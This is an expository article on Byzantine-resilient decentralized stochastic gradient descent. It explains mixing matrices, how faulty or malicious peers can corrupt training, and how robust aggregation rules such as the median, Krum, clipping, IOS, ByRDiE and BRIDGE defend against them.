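# Byzantine-resilient decentralized stochastic gradient algorithms

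## How does decentralized SGD work, and why can one bad neighbour spoil it?

Decentralized stochastic gradient descent (decentralized SGD) lets several computers train one machine-learning model without a central server. Each computer, or peer, keeps its own data and its own copy of the model. It trains its copy on that data, then averages it with the copies of the peers directly linked to it. Byzantine-resilient versions try to train the model correctly even when some peers send false messages, whether through malfunction or by design. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

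In centralized SGD, the more common arrangement, a server collects gradients from every machine, averages them and sends back the updated model, so all traffic passes through it. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave the first analysis showing that removing the server could be an advantage. The total computation stays about the same, but the busiest machine exchanges messages only with its neighbours instead of all n machines. In their tests on up to 112 GPUs, the decentralized method ran up to ten times faster than the centralized one when the network was slow.

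*Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) lists robustness and fault tolerance among the other advantages of decentralized SGD. That is fair for crashes, since no single failure stops the system, but it doesn't necessarily hold when a node sends false information.

### One round of training

The links between peers form a graph, and two peers with a link are neighbours. Peer i has a local loss fᵢ(x), the expected error of a model x on that peer's data. The common objective is the average of the local losses over the honest peers, meaning those that follow the protocol:

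f(x) = (1/number of honest peers) · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Byzantine peers do not enter the sum, because nothing constrains the data they claim to have.

A round has three steps. Each peer i draws a random batch of its data, computes the gradient gᵢ of its loss on that batch, and takes a step of size η:

yᵢ = xᵢ − η gᵢ

It sends yᵢ to its neighbours and receives theirs. Then it replaces its model by a weighted average of what it holds and what it received:

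xᵢ (new) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ

In some papers, each node averages first and then subtracts the gradient taken at its old model. Lian and colleagues note that swapping the two steps does not hurt their analysis.

Four peers connected in a line, A–B–C–D, can illustrate the method. Each peer's model is a single number x, and its local loss is ½(x − a)², where a is 0 for A, 6 for B, 18 for C and 36 for D. The gradient is x − a, and the average loss is lowest at x = 15, the mean of the four a values. All four peers start at x = 0 with step size η = ½, so the gradient step moves them to 0, 3, 9 and 18. Each peer then averages its model with its neighbours' models, giving each neighbour's model a weight of 1/3 and its own the remainder, which is 2/3 for A and D and 1/3 for B and C. The models become 1, 4, 10 and 15. Averaging narrows the gap between the largest and smallest from 18 to 14 and leaves the mean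 at 7.5, halfway from the starting point to the optimum.

The data in this example are heterogeneous, so each of the four peers would end at a different point if it trained alone. With i.i.d. data, every peer draws from the same distribution and the local losses nearly coincide. Convergence proofs usually bound both σ², the noise from using a random batch, and ζ², the average squared distance between a peer's true gradient and the mean gradient. In the example, σ² is zero and ζ² is 189. Heterogeneity matters for defence because a model that looks odd is probably bad when the data are i.i.d., but may come from an honest peer with unusual data when they are heterogeneous.

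### The mixing matrix

The weights wᵢⱼ form the mixing matrix, where row i holds the weights peer i uses in its average and column j holds the weights that peers give to peer j's model. If every row sums to one, peers that already share the same model keep that model after averaging. If every column sums to one, averaging preserves the mean of all peers' models, because peer j contributes yⱼ times the sum of column j to the total of the new models. A matrix with both properties is called doubly stochastic.

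If each peer gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours, the weights lack the second property. On the line of four, A would give weight 1/2 to itself and to B, while B would give 1/3 to each of A, B and C. Column A then sums to 5/6 and column B to 7/6. Repeated averaging would still bring the peers to agreement, but on a weighted mean in which B and C each count one and a half times as much as A or D. With heterogeneous data, the group would therefore train for the wrong objective.

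The usual remedy is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which needs only local information. Two neighbours tell each other their degrees, dᵢ and dⱼ (how many neighbours each has), and both set the weight of their link to

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (max(dᵢ, dⱼ) + 1)

Each peer gives itself the remaining weight, so each row of the table sums to one. The table is symmetric, so each column also sums to one. The weights in the example follow this rule.

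He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, point out that a dishonest neighbour can raise its weight at peer i by understating its degree, but never above 1/(dᵢ + 1). Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, suggest first establishing the network's shape with a discovery protocol that itself withstands Byzantine peers.

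### How fast peers come together

Decentralized SGD without the gradient steps is gossip averaging, in which peers repeat only the averaging. Without Byzantine peers, on a connected graph with doubly stochastic weights, every peer's value converges to the mean of the starting values. The speed depends on the eigenvalues of the mixing matrix. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to full agreement. The next largest in absolute value sets the slowest rate at which disagreement can shrink. For the line of four it is about 0.805, so each round leaves at most about 80.5% of the disagreement, measured as the root-mean-square distance from the mean.

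The spectral gap measures how far this factor lies below 1, but authors define it differently. He and colleagues subtract the factor from 1, which gives 0.195 for the line of four. Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, square the factor before subtracting it, which gives 0.352. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, use a ratio of eigenvalues of another matrix, the Laplacian, which is 0.172 for the same graph. Bounds that contain "the spectral gap" can be compared only after checking which definition each one uses.

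The Laplacian has each peer's total link weight on its diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere. It suits a second way of writing gossip, in which each peer moves towards its neighbours by a multiple of the differences:

xᵢ (new) = xᵢ − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here η is the communication step size, which is separate from the gradient step size. The smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is zero. The second-smallest, called the algebraic connectivity, is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected and grows as the graph becomes harder to disconnect.

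Sparse graphs have small gaps. In Takezawa and colleagues' definition, the gap is 1 when every peer is linked to every other, of order 1/n for a torus (a grid whose edges wrap around) and of order 1/n² for a ring. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (2025) reports a gap of 0.053 at best for a ring of 16 peers, and 0.0034 for a ring of 64.

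Experiments have repeatedly found that the graph matters a lot when peers have heterogeneous data and rather little when their data are similar, whereas older bounds predicted that a small gap would slow decentralized SGD in every case. Takezawa and colleagues reduced this mismatch with a bound whose gradient-noise term depends on all the eigenvalues, not just the worst one. For the line of four, the factor in front of σ² in that term falls from about 1.84 to 0.50. The heterogeneity term still depends on the gap alone.

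### What a Byzantine peer may do

In the standard threat model, a Byzantine peer may send any message, including different messages to different neighbours in the same round. Byzantine peers may collude, and they have full knowledge of the system, including the honest peers' data and models. They cannot directly alter an honest peer's state or tamper with messages between honest peers. An honest peer does not know which of its neighbours are Byzantine. In the setting of *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), it does not know how many are Byzantine either, although many defences require an estimate of that number.

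The honest subgraph, which is the network without the Byzantine peers and their links, must be connected. Otherwise some honest peers can reach each other only through Byzantine ones, and no method can train reliably on all the honest data. For their analysis, He and colleagues build a mixing matrix for this subgraph in which each honest peer adds its Byzantine neighbours' weights to its own. In the line of four, for example, if D is Byzantine, C's weight on itself rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The matrix describes the averaging that honest peers would do if the Byzantine ones were absent. No peer can compute it in practice, because that would require knowing which peers are Byzantine.

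With a server, one counts the Byzantine machines. In a network that count says little. What matters is the Byzantine weight around each honest peer i,

δᵢ = the sum of wᵢⱼ over its Byzantine neighbours j

because this is the share of peer i's next model that comes from hostile messages. Suppose 100 honest peers each have three honest neighbours, and a single Byzantine peer has a link to all 100. Under the Metropolis-Hastings rule an honest report of its degree would leave it a weight of 1/101 everywhere. If it claims a degree of four or less, it gets 1/5. Fewer than one peer in a hundred is Byzantine, yet that peer supplies a fifth of every honest peer's average. Conversely, fifty Byzantine peers whose only outside links lead to one honest peer leave the Byzantine weight at zero around all the others. Only in a complete graph with equal weights do the two ways of counting agree. Gaucher and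 colleagues add that the same network can be safe or unsafe depending on where the Byzantine peers sit. How much Byzantine weight any algorithm can survive depends on the connectivity of the honest subgraph, and a later section gives the limits.

### One bad neighbour

After the honest round, the line of four has models 1, 4, 10 and 15. D now turns Byzantine, so the honest objective becomes the average loss of A, B and C, which is lowest at 8. In this example, the gradient step is zero from here on, so that only the averaging changes the models.

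C will compute (4 + 10 + D's message)/3. An attacker controlling D who wants to set C to 200 therefore sends 586. Sending −14 would have set C to 0. In the next round, B averages its own 5, A's 2 and C's 200, and gets 69. One round later, A jumps from 3 to 25, even though it has no link to C or D.

| | A | B | C | Message from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 (honest) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
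| After round 2 | 2 | 5 | 200 | 586 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 69 | 200 | 395 |
| After round 4 | 25 | 90.7 | 200 | 331 |

A, B and C each applied the protocol correctly to what they received, and still passed the error on. Real gradient steps would pull C partway back towards its own data between rounds, but the attacker can counter this by sending a larger number.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved the general result for peers that average their own model equally with their neighbours' models. To shift the model of an honest peer τ links away by a vector v, a Byzantine peer adds a multiple of v to the model it would honestly have sent. The multiplier is the product of (number of neighbours + 1) over every honest peer on the path, including the target. Each of those peers divides the incoming error by its own factor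 when it averages, so after τ rounds the target's model is off by v. In the example, B is two links from D, and the multiplier is 3 × 3 = 9. D's message of 586 exceeded the honest 15 by 571, so B's model in round 3 was too high by 571/9, or about 63.

The proof assumes a single path between the two peers and uses the version of the update that averages first, so no gradient step alters the error on its way. With several shortest paths, or with the gradient step first, the multiplier changes. The peers along the way end up further off than the target, as when C was off by 190 and B by 63. The attack also needs large messages. If every peer has ten neighbours, shifting a model three links away takes a message 1,331 times the size of the shift, which even a crude check would detect.

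But the attack also works with values of ordinary size. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) describes a "lazy" attacker that sends the same value in every round. Under gossip averaging, all honest peers converge to that value because the attacker is the only peer that never updates. A second such attacker with a different value prevents agreement. For example, if four peers form a line and the Byzantine peers at the two ends repeat 0 and 90, the two honest peers between them settle at 30 and 60. A single Byzantine peer linked to both honest peers can have the same effect, because it can send 0 to one and 90 to the other.

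These two attacks damage different things. Decentralized training has to reach consensus, meaning that honest peers' models come together, and a low loss on the honest peers' combined data. Yang and colleagues write the task as minimising the average loss subject to all models being equal. The single lazy attacker leaves the models in consensus but with a high loss. Peers that ignore their neighbours and train alone are safe from every attack and may do well on their own data, but they never reach consensus and learn nothing from one another. A defence has to achieve both goals, and a proof or experiment that covers only one does not establish the other.

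In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits on 20 peers, with each pair linked with probability 1/2. Two of the peers were Byzantine and broadcast random numbers between −1 and 0 in place of their models. Although stronger attacks exist and the peers used full local gradients, which have no batch noise, decentralized gradient descent with plain averaging collapsed. The variants that screened the received models, discarding some values before averaging, stayed close to the accuracy they had reached without any attack.

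## Why can a server's robust aggregation rule not simply be copied to every peer?

Researchers first designed defences against Byzantine machines for training with a server, where the machines send gradients rather than models. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine machine can set a weighted average of the gradients to any vector, as long as every gradient has a non-zero weight. The server therefore needs a non-linear aggregation rule. Designers of decentralized methods later borrowed several such rules, some of which failed even without an attack.

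### The rules designed for a server

Suppose a server receives one gradient from each of m machines, a fraction μ of which are Byzantine. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server sorts the m values of each coordinate, drops the same fraction from each end and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Trimming is safe only if the fraction dropped from each end is at least μ, so the server needs an upper bound on μ, and too high a bound can reduce accuracy. The median needs no such bound. If each machine holds s examples, the trimmed mean's error is of order μ/√s + 1/√(sm), which no algorithm can improve for strongly convex losses, apart from logarithmic factors. The median's error bound has an extra term of order 1/s, so its guarantee is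 weaker when machines hold little data.

The median and the trimmed mean both worked well in tests. In one test, 40 machines trained a digit classifier, and two of them used reversed labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). Accuracy was 76.8% with plain averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0% when there were no Byzantine machines.

The geometric median is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the gradients:

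minimise over v: Σᵢ ‖v − xᵢ‖

The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances to the vectors, so a distant vector has no more influence on it than a near one. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the mean. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the received gradients. For each gradient xᵢ, the server sums the squared distances to the n − q − 2 nearest other gradients, then picks the gradient with the lowest total. If the sum included all the other gradients, two attackers could defeat the rule. One would send a distant vector to shift the mean of all the gradients, and the other would send exactly that mean, which always has the smallest sum of squared distances. Krum requires a value for q, and n must exceed 2q + 2.

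An attacker can still put a large error into one coordinate of a long vector without moving the whole vector far. To prevent this, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) introduced Bulyan in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* and proved that it cuts the attacker's leeway to order 1/√d for a model with d coordinates. According to *FedGraM* (2025), the server starts with n gradients, of which up to q may be Byzantine. It applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the gradient closest to the rule's output into a selected set, until the set holds n − 2q gradients. In each coordinate, it then averages the n − 4q selected values closest to their median. This requires that fewer than a quarter of the gradients be Byzantine.

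Centered clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, discards nothing. The server starts from a reference point v and shortens each gradient's difference from v to at most a radius τ before averaging:

v + (1/n) · Σᵢ CLIP(xᵢ − v, τ), where CLIP(u, τ) = min(1, τ/‖u‖) · u

One message can move the result by at most τ/n. The server can repeat the step, using the result as the new v. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) explains that in practice the machines send momentum, a running average of their gradients, and the server uses the previous round's aggregate as its reference.

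A one-dimensional example shows how the outputs differ. Four honest machines send 2, 3, 4 and 7, which average 4, and a Byzantine machine sends 100. The example omits Bulyan, whose benefit appears only in many dimensions.

| Rule | What the server must supply | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | nothing | 23.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | nothing | 4 |
| Geometric median | nothing | 4 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | upper bound on the Byzantine fraction | 4.67 |
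| Krum (q = 1) | q | 3 |
| Centered clipping (v = 5, τ = 3) | reference point and radius | 4.8 |

Even at a server, rules based on the middle of the data can estimate the mean poorly. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which each honest gradient is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but with an odd number of machines the median, Krum and Bulyan always return +1 or −1, no matter how many machines take part and even if all are honest. In a more realistic test, half of the training digits came from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. Models trained with the median, the geometric median and Krum learned only the two most common classes.

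Any aggregation rule that uses only the current round's gradients provably leaves a lasting error in the worst case, because attackers can hide a small push within the gradient noise and repeat it every round. Momentum averages out the noise in honest gradients over many rounds, so a persistent push stands out.

### What changes without the server

A server receives gradients that were all computed at the same model, so honest ones differ only because of batch noise and data. In decentralized SGD, peers exchange models, which also differ because each neighbour started the round with different parameters. In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) say the new difficulty is that each peer maintains its own model instead of sharing a server's single global model, and that bringing these models together under attack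 is hard.

Aggregating models instead of gradients also increases the effect of errors. An error e in the server's aggregated gradient shifts the model by only ηe, where η is the step size, whereas an error e in a peer's aggregated model shifts that model by all of e. A peer can therefore tolerate aggregation errors only about as large as a gradient step, which is hard to achieve unless the honest peers' models are already close together.

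A peer also receives fewer messages than a server. On a ring it holds three models, including its own. That is enough for a median that tolerates one bad model, but Krum with q = 1 needs five. If a peer with four neighbours trims the two highest and two lowest of their values in each coordinate, only its own model is left.

In one respect the peer is better off than the server, because it holds one model it can trust, its own. Wu and colleagues therefore write a decentralized rule in the general form

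new model = (1 − r) · A(own model, received models) + r · own model

where A is the borrowed rule and r is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The choice of r does not solve the problem of agreement, though. A server's output is a single vector, and every machine continues from it, so even a poor rule keeps the machines together. Peers apply the same rule to different sets of models and get different results. In gossip averaging, distant neighbours keep their weight and pull the peers together, whereas a rule that discards distant models may remove exactly this pull.

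### Two groups that never meet

Wu and colleagues show the failure in what they call the two-castle problem, which has six honest peers and no attacker. Peers 1, 2 and 3 form one castle, and peers 4, 5 and 6 form the other. Each peer is linked to both other peers in its own castle and to two of the three in the other, so the network is dense, with 12 of the 15 possible links.

Suppose each model is a single number x. Peers in the first castle have the loss (x − z₁)² with z₁ = 0, and those in the second have (x − z₂)² with z₂ = 10, so the average loss is lowest at x = 5. Suppose also that the three peers in the first castle currently hold 0 and those in the second hold 10. Every peer is then at the minimum of its own loss, so its gradient is zero and the gradient step doesn't change its model.

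Next, the peers aggregate with the median. Peer 1 has its own 0, two more zeros from its castle and two tens from the other, so its median is 0. Peers 2 and 3 have the same five numbers. Each peer in the second castle has 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, so its median is 10. No model changes, so every later round is the same. Mixing in some of the peer's own model does not help, because that model equals the median.

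The geometric median and Krum also give these outputs. Under Krum with q = 1, a zero at peer 1 has a score of 0 because its two nearest values are also zeros, while a ten has a score of 100. The table compares these rules with two others after one exchange. Here the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest neighbour values and averages the rest with the peer's own model.

| Rule | Peers 1–3 | Peers 4–6 | Gap |
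|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Median, geometric median or Krum | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Equal-weight average | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The peers can reach this starting position even if they all begin with the same model. Suppose all six begin at 5 with step size ¼. The first gradient step takes one castle to 2.5 and the other to 7.5. Each peer's median is then its own castle's value, because its castle always supplies three of its five models, so the other castle has no influence on its training. The next round takes the castles to 1.25 and 8.75, and they continue towards 0 and 10.

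To withstand any two bad models out of five, the median must be able to disregard any two, including those from two honest peers whose unusual data makes them look like colluding attackers. A server using the median might favour the larger group, but it would still send everyone the same model.

This example is a worst case. Wu and colleagues used a larger two-castle network, with ten honest and two Byzantine peers, to train a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Each peer had images of only one digit. With no attack, weighted averaging reached 91.7% accuracy, the geometric median 89.3%, the median 77.6% and Krum 17.5%. Yet the mean squared distance of the peers' models from their average was at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three robust rules, so the peers had converged to nearly the same, less accurate model rather than splitting into camps. In a random network, the median left a visible disagreement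 of 2 × 10⁻², also without an attack. When the data were i.i.d., all three rules came within about one percentage point of averaging in the two-castle network, so differences between the peers' data caused most of the loss in accuracy.

### Agreement on the wrong objective

Wu and colleagues show that peers may train for the wrong objective even when their aggregation rule gives every honest peer exactly the equal-weight average of its own model and its honest neighbours' models, whatever the attackers send.

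Return to the line of four peers A–B–C–D, all honest, with losses ½(x − aᵢ)² and a = 0, 6, 18 and 36. The average loss is lowest at 15. One round of training is

xᵢ (new) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − η(xⱼ − aⱼ))

Equal weights in each neighbourhood give B and C extra influence, as the previous section noted. To find where the peers end up, look for influence weights pᵢ that sum to one and that a round of averaging leaves unchanged, meaning that Σᵢ pᵢwᵢⱼ = pⱼ for every j. On this line they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiply each peer's update by its pᵢ and add the four together. The weighted average y = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ then follows a simple rule:

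y (new) = (1 − η) y + η Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ

The last sum is 0.2·0 + 0.3·6 + 0.3·18 + 0.2·36 = 14.4. Starting from 0 with η = ½, y moves to 7.2, 10.8, 12.6 and on towards 14.4 rather than 15. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, all four models converge to 14.4, which minimises Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ(x) instead of the average loss.

The error is small on this line but can be large in other networks. In a star with one hub and nine outer peers, the same equal weights give the hub 36% of the influence instead of 10%. If x = 100 is best for the hub's data and x = 0 is best for everyone else's, the peers settle at about 36 instead of the correct 10.

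Only a doubly stochastic mixing matrix makes all the pᵢ equal for a connected network. Rules copied from a server usually treat every received model alike, which corresponds to equal weights within each neighbourhood. In an irregular network, these weights generally do not form a doubly stochastic matrix. Methods such as push-sum correct unequal influence in networks without attackers, but Wu and colleagues point out that these methods need extra transmissions, which are harder to defend. Unequal influence does little harm when the data are i.i.d., because any weighting of nearly identical losses has nearly the same minimum.

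### Measuring a rule: the virtual mixing matrix and the contraction constant

To analyse both faults together, Wu and colleagues compare what a rule returns with an ideal average that contains no Byzantine models. For each honest peer i, choose weights wᵢⱼ on itself and its honest neighbours that sum to one, and let

x̄ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

These weights form the virtual mixing matrix W. It is virtual because no peer computes with it. The matrix that He and colleagues build for the honest subgraph, described in the previous section, is of this kind. The contraction constant ρ then bounds how far the rule's output can be from the ideal average, relative to the spread of the honest models:

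‖output at peer i − x̄ᵢ‖ ≤ ρ · max over honest j (peer i and its neighbours) of ‖xⱼ − x̄ᵢ‖

The bound must hold for every honest peer, whatever its Byzantine neighbours send. The rule behaves like ordinary averaging among honest peers when ρ = 0, but at ρ = 1 its output may be as far from the ideal average as the most distant honest model is. With a small ρ, attackers can also do little when honest models nearly coincide.

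In the two-castle example with equal weights, peer 1's ideal average is 4. The median returns 0, an error of 4, and the farthest honest model, at 10, is 6 away from the ideal average. So ρ is at least 4/6, or about 0.67, even with no attackers. A rule doesn't have a unique pair (ρ, W), because ρ depends on the choice of W. Wu and colleagues leave the search for the best pair to future work.

Two further quantities complete the description. The first measures unequal influence:

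χ² = (1/N) Σⱼ (sum of column j of W − 1)²

where N is the number of honest peers. It is zero exactly when W is doubly stochastic, 1/36 for equal weights on the line of four, and 1.44 for the star. The other is the disagreement H, the mean squared distance of the honest models from their average x̄. In the two-castle example H stays at 25 for ever.

### The three parts of the final error

The main theorem of Wu and colleagues bounds the squared gradient of the true objective at the average honest model, averaged over all rounds. For non-convex losses this is the usual measure of success, because it is zero at a minimum, though also at other stationary points. As training continues, the bound approaches a constant times

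(ρ²N + χ²) · [ (σ²/N) · ΣH + σ² + ζ²ₘₐₓ ]

Here σ² bounds the batch noise, ΣH is the expected disagreement summed over all rounds, and ζ²ₘₐₓ is the largest squared distance between one peer's true gradient and the mean gradient. The previous section used the average squared distance instead. For the line of four, the largest is 441 and the average is 189, so one unusual peer can dominate this bound.

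The estimation error ρ²N comes from the gap between the rule's output and the ideal average, and it also exists with a server. The mixing error χ² and the consensus error ΣH appear only in a network. Because the formula is a product, disagreement among peers amplifies the other two errors. If H does not decay, as in the two-castle example, ΣH grows without limit and the bound gives no guarantee.

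The proof by Wu and colleagues shows why smaller steps cannot remove the error. In an ideal round, the average model would move by −η times the mean gradient. They split the deviation from this into three pieces and divide each by η to compare it with a gradient. The first arises because peers compute gradients at different models, the second because unequal column sums shift the average, and the third because the rule's output differs from x̄ᵢ. The squares of the last two grow with the squared distances between the models after the local gradient step, divided by η². Even if peers begin a round with identical models, the local step separates them by squared distances of order η²(σ² + ζ²ₘₐₓ), so the η² cancels and σ² + ζ²ₘₐₓ remains. Variance reduction or momentum can remove the part due to batch noise, but the part due to heterogeneity stays unless ρ and χ are both zero.

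A second theorem says when the disagreement fades. The network that W describes must be connected, and the contraction constant must satisfy

ρ < λ / (8√N)

For a symmetric, doubly stochastic W, λ is the spectral gap as Takezawa and colleagues define it. Under this condition, the expected disagreement in any round is at most of order η²(σ² + ζ²ₘₐₓ), multiplied by 12(1 − ω)/ω³, where ω = λ − 8ρ√N. The multiplier grows rapidly as ρ nears the limit. If the step size is proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the disagreement in each round is of order 1/K, so its sum over all rounds stays bounded.

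The condition is very strict. In the two-castle network with equal weights, λ is 0.96, so ρ must be below 0.049. The median fails with a ρ of 0.67, but so does the trimmed mean with 0.11, even though it cut the gap between the castles to a third in one exchange. The condition is therefore sufficient for consensus but far from necessary. It also becomes stricter as the network grows. With 100 honest peers, all linked to one another, ρ must be below 0.0125. This is partly because the proof uses a loose bound, replacing the largest squared distance among N peers with the sum of all N.

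### Which rules meet the two design conditions

Wu and colleagues use this analysis to derive two requirements for a decentralized rule. Robust contractive aggregation (RCA) means that ρ is below λ/(8√N). Robust doubly stochastic aggregation (RDSA) means that the virtual mixing matrix is doubly stochastic, so χ² = 0.

Their comparison gives the order of ρ in a complete network, where μ is the fraction of peers that are Byzantine, n is the total number of peers and q is the assumed number of Byzantine peers. A "yes" under RCA applies when μ is small enough. The RDSA column refers to general, incomplete networks. The table also includes three rules not yet described. FABA, a server rule, repeatedly discards the vector farthest from the average. IOS, which Wu and colleagues propose, does the same but weights the averages by a mixing matrix. ClippedGossip, which they call self-centered clipping,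 clips around the peer's own model.

| Rule | Order of ρ | RCA | RDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 + μ | no | no |
| Geometric median | (1 − μ)/(1 − 2μ) | no | no |
| Krum | n − q | no | no |
| Trimmed mean | μ(1 − μ)/(1 − 2μ)² | yes | no |
| Centered clipping | μ | yes | no |
| FABA | μ/(1 − 3μ) | yes | no |
| ClippedGossip | μ | yes | yes |
| IOS | μ/(1 − 3μ) | yes | yes |

Wu and colleagues find that ρ is always greater than 1 for the median, the geometric median and Krum, even when the Byzantine share μ is zero. The two-castle failure is an example of this problem. For the other rules, ρ shrinks towards zero as μ does.

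In the experiments, failing RCA reduced accuracy more than failing RDSA. Wu and colleagues built an irregular "octopus" network to expose the mixing error, again giving each peer data for only one digit, and compared rules that differ mainly in whether they satisfy RDSA. Without an attack, centered clipping and FABA each reached 89.3% accuracy, and ClippedGossip and IOS each reached 90.2%. The difference is about one percentage point, compared with a loss of 14 points for the median in the two-castle network. However, the star example suggests that less favourable data could make the mixing error much larger.

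ClippedGossip's two ticks need qualifying, because its small ρ depends on clipping radii that vary over time and that a peer could set only by estimating the honest models. With a fixed radius, ClippedGossip fell to 32% in the octopus network when Byzantine peers sent the honest average with its sign reversed. To use IOS, a peer needs only an estimate of how many of its neighbours are Byzantine.

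Later work by Ling's group keeps the framework but does not require both conditions. *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* (Ye and Ling, 2024) lists trimmed mean, IOS and ClippedGossip as the rules with proven guarantees in decentralized training, even though trimmed mean's virtual mixing matrix is generally not doubly stochastic. The resulting unequal influence among peers adds a bounded error, which may be tolerable, but without a small enough ρ the theory does not guarantee that the peers reach consensus at all.

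## How do ByRDiE and BRIDGE trim models coordinate by coordinate?

ByRDiE (2017), BRIDGE (2019) and RESIST (2025), three algorithms from Waheed Bajwa's group at Rutgers University, brought the coordinate-wise trimmed mean into decentralized learning. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each coordinate before averaging the rest. The algorithms differ in how much of the model peers exchange at once and how often they compute gradients.

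### ByRDiE: one coordinate at a time

Decentralized methods that withstood Byzantine peers already existed for models consisting of a single number. A peer can sort numbers and discard the extremes, so any hostile value that survives lies between honest ones, but vectors have no such order to sort by. Yang and Bajwa (2017) note in *ByRDiE* that an earlier method for agreeing on vectors required each peer's number of neighbours to grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, which is impractical for most learning problems.

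ByRDiE, short for Byzantine-resilient distributed coordinate descent, avoids vectors altogether. Coordinate descent minimises a function of many variables by changing one variable at a time while the others stay fixed, and going through all of them repeatedly. For a model with d coordinates, one sweep therefore consists of d single-number problems. To work on coordinate k, every honest peer repeats these steps T times:

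1. Send the current value of coordinate k to all neighbours and receive theirs.
2. Drop the b smallest and the b largest of the received values, where b is an upper bound on the number of Byzantine peers in the whole network.
3. Average the remaining values with its own.
4. Subtract the step size times the k-th component of its local gradient.

All peers then move on to coordinate k + 1.

A larger T brings the peers closer to agreement on each coordinate before they move to the next, but makes each sweep longer. Yang and Bajwa tried four values of T on 50 peers, five of them Byzantine. Accuracy rose fastest at first with T = 1, although the peers' models also differed most. The models stayed close throughout with T = 4, but learning was slowest.

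A sweep requires a lot of communication and computation for large models. It takes T·d rounds of communication. With T = 1, each link carries no more numbers than in a single exchange of complete models, but they are spread over d messages, and a peer must process the replies to one message before sending the next. Each step also needs a fresh gradient component. The usual way of computing gradients in a neural network produces all the components together, so a peer computes a full gradient and uses only one number from it. For a network with 100,000 parameters, a sweep with T = 1 takes 100,000 rounds and about as many gradient computations at every peer.

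### BRIDGE: whole models in every round

Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, removed the loop over coordinates. In BRIDGE (Byzantine-resilient decentralized gradient descent), each honest peer j carries out one round as follows:

1. Broadcast its model xⱼ to its neighbours.
2. Receive their models.
3. In each coordinate separately, drop the b largest and the b smallest of the neighbours' values.
4. Average the rest with its own value.
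5. Subtract the step size times its local gradient, computed at the model it broadcast.

If peer j has nⱼ neighbours, its new value in coordinate k is

xⱼₖ (new) = [own value + sum of the kept neighbour values] / (nⱼ − 2b + 1) − ηₜ · ∂fⱼ/∂xₖ

The step size ηₜ shrinks over time, for example in proportion to 1/t. The peer computes the gradient on all of its local data, so the proofs for BRIDGE do not cover random batches.

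For example, a peer might have seven neighbours and b = 2. In one coordinate, its own value is 8, its five honest neighbours send 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and its two Byzantine neighbours send −50 and 5. The peer drops the two lowest received values, −50 and 2, and the two highest, 6 and 7. It then averages the remaining three with its own value to get (3 + 4 + 5 + 8)/4 = 5. If the gradient component is 10 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 5 − 1 = 4. Averaging all eight values would have given −1.875 before the gradient step.

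The 5 is also the mean of the six honest values, but that is luck. Other messages move the result:

| Byzantine neighbours send | Neighbour values kept | Average with own value 8 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 and 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| −50 and −50 | 2, 3, 4 | 4.25 |
| 100 and 100 | 4, 6, 7 | 6.25 |
| 7 and 7 | 4, 6, 7 | 6.25 |

The average stays between 4.25 and 6.25 whatever the attackers send. They gain nothing from huge numbers, since sending two copies of the largest honest neighbour value does the same damage as sending two values of 100. The damage occurs because the peer trims as many values from the bottom as from the top, so it drops the honest values 2 and 3.

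A peer may keep values from different neighbours in different coordinates, so its new model can combine parts of many models. BRIDGE also keeps no record of which neighbours it trimmed, so a peer that malfunctions and then recovers can contribute again at once.

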